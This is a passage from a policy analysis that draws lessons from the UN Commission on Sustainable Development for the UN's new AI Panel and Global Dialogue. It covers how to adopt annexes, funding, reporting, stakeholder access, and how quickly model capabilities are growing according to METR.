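If governments try to adopt all six annexes by consensus as one text, a few that refuse to accept duties for online platforms will also block the largely unrelated guidelines on how governments buy AI. If each annex independently had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a blocking objection, the whole text would pass only about 53 per cent of the time. A few objectors could not stop the text if governments voted on it, but a state that disliked one annex would have a reason to vote against all six.

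If governments adopted the annexes separately, the second would probably fail or end up very weak, but the others could still pass. The sixth is the simplest, because the Secretary-General would write it and governments would only have to ask him for it. The fourth needs no help from the companies or countries that lead in AI, since any government can change how it buys software.

Camelli and de Mooij defend a single framework by arguing that climate, migration and pandemic policy advanced only when governments brought scattered initiatives together. A better argument is that a single framework lets countries trade concessions. Rich countries might pay for part of the third annex in return for support on the first, and each annex might fail without the other. If governments decided on each annex separately, one side could more easily get what it wanted and then refuse to give anything in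 return.

At CSD-9 in 2001, delegates kept this advantage by trading concessions across subjects and writing the results as five decisions. Governments could do the same here by negotiating the annexes on testing and access together and adopting them as two texts on the same day. The other four annexes would stay out of the deal. A state could still break its side of the deal later, but it could also do that under a single text, since Camelli and de Mooij describe the annexes as frameworks rather than binding obligations.

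Whichever method governments choose, the first annex would also require the Panel to go beyond its mandate. Camelli and de Mooij expect the Panel to define evaluation protocols and recommend benchmarks, but under resolution 79/325 it summarises existing research and does not prescribe policy. Governments would have to change the mandate or give the job to someone else.

The best argument against negotiating a text is that nobody can block a co-chairs' summary. A summary is enough to show where governments stand, and in Geneva it probably served better than a weak declaration would have. But it binds nobody, and it cannot create a fund or give an agency a task. Governments have to adopt a text to do those things, and a short text on a single subject is the safest.

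### Agendas fixed years ahead

The evidence against long agendas is mostly participants' opinion, but the order of events supports that opinion. After the energy talks failed in 2007, the commission moved on to agriculture because it came next in the programme.

The Dialogue is much more flexible, because each pair of co-chairs chooses the main topics from the Assembly's broad list. The Panel can also publish a short brief when something new comes up. The roadmap would be more rigid. Governments would endorse its six annexes in the first six months and finish negotiating them a year and a half later, with no obvious way to add a problem that appeared in between.

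A fixed agenda does give people time to prepare. The experts who worked on energy before CSD-9 knew their subject two years ahead. A small country with two AI specialists cannot prepare for a topic announced in March and discussed in May. The compromise that the commission's members rejected in 2003 would suit the Dialogue well. It would fix one or two themes and leave another open.

### Reports that nobody can compare

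The commission's national reports achieved little, partly because nobody could use them to compare countries. It is less clear whether comparable reports would have changed what governments did, and the argument that they would rests mostly on an analogy with the climate treaty.

Neither AI body collects national reports, but these would be of limited use now because governments have not yet agreed on commitments to report on. The commission had Agenda 21 and the forum has the Sustainable Development Goals, while the Dialogue has only a summary that no government had to approve.

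Reporting on incidents is a better place to start than reporting on policies, because a government or company can report that an AI system caused harm without agreeing on what its AI policy should be. But the reports are useful only if everyone means the same thing by an incident. Participants in a discussion described by Tanner and colleagues noted that different methods could make comparison between jurisdictions meaningless. New York and California have coordinated their definitions for this reason, and the OECD has a classification that others could adopt. The Dialogue could recommend a common definition without examining any country's record.

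The forum's history is the main argument against requiring comparable reports. It got nearly every country to report by letting each one choose the scope and format. If it had required a common format, the developing countries that feared comparison in 1993 might have refused to report at all. An AI body that made a few questions compulsory and left the rest to each country would lose fewer countries than one that required a full template.

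### Attendance by one ministry

Participants often complained that the commission attracted mainly environment ministers, but comparing its sessions does not show that a wider mix of ministers helped governments reach agreement. The argument for a wider mix is about what governments do at home afterwards, and it is largely a matter of opinion.

More than 60 ministers came to Geneva. The co-chairs of the next Dialogue should publish a breakdown by portfolio, which would be more informative than the total. The US delegation shows why portfolios matter. Its speaker came from the White House science office, but a month earlier, according to Tanner and colleagues, President Trump had signed an order on advanced AI models that gave the leading roles to three other agencies: the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency.

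However, a delegation from a technology ministry at least understands the subject, and a finance minister with five minutes to speak may add little. It would make more sense to choose ministries by topic, such as labour ministries for a session on jobs and finance ministries when governments discuss a fund. The General Assembly excluded military AI from the Dialogue's work, so defence ministries are likely to stay away whatever the co-chairs do.

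### Tasks without money

Lack of money limited the commission from the start but does not explain its decline. The evidence therefore supports the narrow lesson that governments should not give a body a task unless someone has agreed to pay for it.

The AI bodies fail this test. The General Assembly gave them no new money, and Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) named funding as one of their three main problems, along with the rivalry between the US and China and the lack of enforcement. According to Chesterman, there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious at the 2024 summit that called for both bodies. The gap is largest on access to AI. More than 150 countries have no AI computing hubs, according to ITU figures cited by Camelli and de Mooij, and another declaration would not provide the money to build them.

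However, a strict rule against unfunded tasks could stop useful work. The ten-year framework on consumption began with a trust fund for voluntary contributions and a secretariat at an existing agency, and it outlasted the commission that drafted it. Voluntary funding has its own problems, as the dispute over the Panel's donors shows. Independence matters most for the Panel, so pooled funding is safer there than separate grants. But a computing hub in West Africa funded by a single donor with a commercial interest may be better than no hub.

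### Expert groups before negotiations

Two of the commission's sessions support this recommendation. The commission agreed on energy in 2001, after government experts had prepared the text, but failed to agree in 2007, after much less preparation. The politics had also changed, so the comparison is suggestive but not conclusive.

The Panel's members are independent scientists who assess evidence, whereas the energy experts represented governments, drafted wording for them to negotiate, and could warn ministers which paragraphs would cause trouble. The Dialogue has nobody to do this work between the Panel and the two co-chairs. Camelli and de Mooij suggest that rapporteurs and outside experts write technical notes setting out the options. Government experts would also need to read those notes and say which options their governments could accept.

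The strongest counterexample is the group of government experts that has met every year since 2017 to discuss autonomous weapons. Chesterman describes its progress as "halting, at best", held up by arguments about how to define such a weapon and what counts as meaningful human control. Governments agreed to start developing rules only in November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, and did not decide whether the rules would be binding, The Science Diplomat reported. Experts who represent governments can delay decisions as well as prepare them. Weapons are a harder case than most subjects the Dialogue covers, but the lesson is to give an expert group one subject and a deadline, as the group on energy had.

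### Decisions with a review date

The commission scheduled sessions to check on its 2005 decisions on water, but the evidence that this helped is weak. Experience at other institutions offers some support for scheduled reviews. Cihon and colleagues recommend periodic renegotiation and sunset clauses, under which a rule expires unless governments renew it, and say such designs have often worked.

The AI bodies themselves are due for review in the General Assembly's 2027–2028 session, which may decide whether to continue them, but no date is set for reviewing their results. Nobody has to follow up on the four areas of convergence in the Geneva summary. The new co-chairs could fix this with little effort by attaching a date and a responsible agency to each common understanding.

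A review also gives opponents another chance to overturn a decision, and the size of this risk depends on what happens if governments cannot agree. Under a sunset clause, a state that wants a programme to end only has to block its renewal, which is easy in a body that works by consensus. If the programme continues unless governments agree to change it, that state has to persuade the others. Sunset clauses make sense for technical rules that may go out of date. A fund or a reporting system needs a review that leaves it in place by default, because countries will not train staff for something that may disappear in two years.

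### Spin-off bodies for ripe subjects

The commission's best results came from subjects it passed on to separate bodies or treaties, namely forests, oceans and hazardous chemicals. This evidence comes from individual cases, and their results were uneven. The chemicals procedure became binding law, while six years of forest talks mainly led to another forum.

The difference suggests that an issue should count as "ripe" when governments agree on what they want done and an organisation is willing and able to do it. The consumption framework met both conditions in 2012, when UNEP was ready to run it. Mining met only the first, and the agreed text produced no results.

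Child protection comes closest among the Dialogue's subjects. The G7 declared support for age-appropriate AI systems for children, Guterres proposed a pledge, and the co-chairs listed it as an area of convergence. Access to AI is another candidate. EJIL: Talk! considers it the theme most likely to produce commitments, partly because it fits the UN's development work. It still needs a funder.

More than a hundred institutions already deal with AI, so founding another is hard to justify. Small countries can barely attend the existing meetings, and each new secretariat competes for the same few specialists. When a subject is ready for action, the Dialogue should therefore pass it to an existing agency if possible. The Dialogue would lose some of its most promising topics, and ministers would have less reason to attend. The commission faced the same problem, but a forum does little to advance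 a subject by keeping it only to remain important.

### Stakeholder access

Participants agreed more widely on the value of giving outside groups access than on almost anything else about the commission. This agreement is better evidence that participants were satisfied than that outside groups had influence, because the dialogues with these groups often had little effect on the negotiated text.

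The Dialogue has copied the Commission's openness to outside organisations, but it has also inherited the problem that attending costs money. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* praises the co-chairs for bringing a wide range of organisations to Geneva. Chatham House warned before the first session that travel costs and visas could keep some people away from meetings in Geneva and New York. Camelli and de Mooij propose online consultations, regional workshops and targets for the balance between different kinds of participant.

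The co-chairs could also publish a list of the main proposals they received, with a sentence on what they did with each. This would be tedious with the 1,500 written submissions before Geneva, but the co-chairs could group similar ones. A small organisation in Nairobi could then see whether its proposal had any effect without sending anyone to New York.

The most serious objection to open access is that it helps those with the most money. Large companies can attend every meeting and hire people to follow the drafts, and Camelli and de Mooij worry that small states may end up negotiating with firms as well as with other governments. The commission had the opposite problem, because business mostly lost interest in it. Excluding companies from AI bodies would leave governments without much of the information they need, so companies should be allowed to give evidence and answer questions, but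 governments should write the text.

### How far the analogy holds

The commission dealt with water, farming and forests, where nearly every government's policies matter, but most governments have little direct influence over frontier AI. Chesterman points out that a few private firms decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. In the Digital Compact, governments commit to keeping their digital laws consistent with human rights, but they only "call on" companies to respect those rights. Only a few states have real power over the companies, as the United States does through its export controls on advanced chips.

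This weakens any lesson based on broad participation. Voting allowed the forum to keep adopting declarations over American objections, but outvoting the US on how its companies test their models would change very little. This also strengthens the case for separate texts, because the US or China might accept one on testing while refusing the rest. Most countries have their own decisions to make on government use of AI, schools, labour and access, so the commission's experience applies much more directly to those issues.

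Secrecy is a bigger problem for AI bodies than it was for the commission. Governments often sent the commission incomplete reports, but few of the facts about their forests or water were secret. AI companies have commercial reasons to hide how their models work. The US government has set up a voluntary scheme that gives it early access to some advanced models, but the process for deciding which models it covers is classified. Even an examiner with access may be unable to publish what it finds. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, one of the leading developers. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

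The lesson about comparable public reports therefore applies less to frontier AI, because a standard form is of little use if the important answers are confidential. But METR had kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Governments could require the same disclosure in any report to a UN body, so that readers would at least know whether anything important was missing. Some participants in the Brookings discussion wanted a clear division between what companies publish and what they show only to evaluators. The UN would need technically capable evaluators it could trust, and it has few of its own.

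AI probably differs most from the commission's subjects in how fast it changes. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) track the "time horizon" of AI models for METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. On mostly software tasks, it is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows roughly tenfold between yearly meetings, and would grow about a hundredfold over the 24 months of the roadmap if the trend continued.

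The growth rate is fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, which still implies growth of about 8 to 13 times a year. The individual horizons are less certain, and the estimates could be off by more than a factor of two.

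By November 2026, METR was already estimating a faster rate than any in the Panel's July report. A yearly report will almost inevitably be out of date on such points, so the Panel's short briefs may be more useful to negotiators than its main report.

Some policy questions change slowly even as AI models complete longer software tasks. A ministry's rules for buying software, or a country's shortage of computing power, will look much the same in a year. A yearly meeting and a two-year plan are reasonable for these subjects. That schedule is too slow for tests of advanced models, so governments would do better to let a technical body update the tests between meetings.

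AI changes quickly, which gives AI bodies more reason to avoid fixed agendas and to set review dates. For technical decisions, those reviews should probably come after months rather than years. Long expert preparation is also harder to justify. A group that spent two years on model testing, as the commission's experts did on energy, could finish with careful wording about systems that nobody used any more. A few months on a narrow question is more realistic. Keeping decisions separate also helps, because governments can replace an outdated one without reopening the others.
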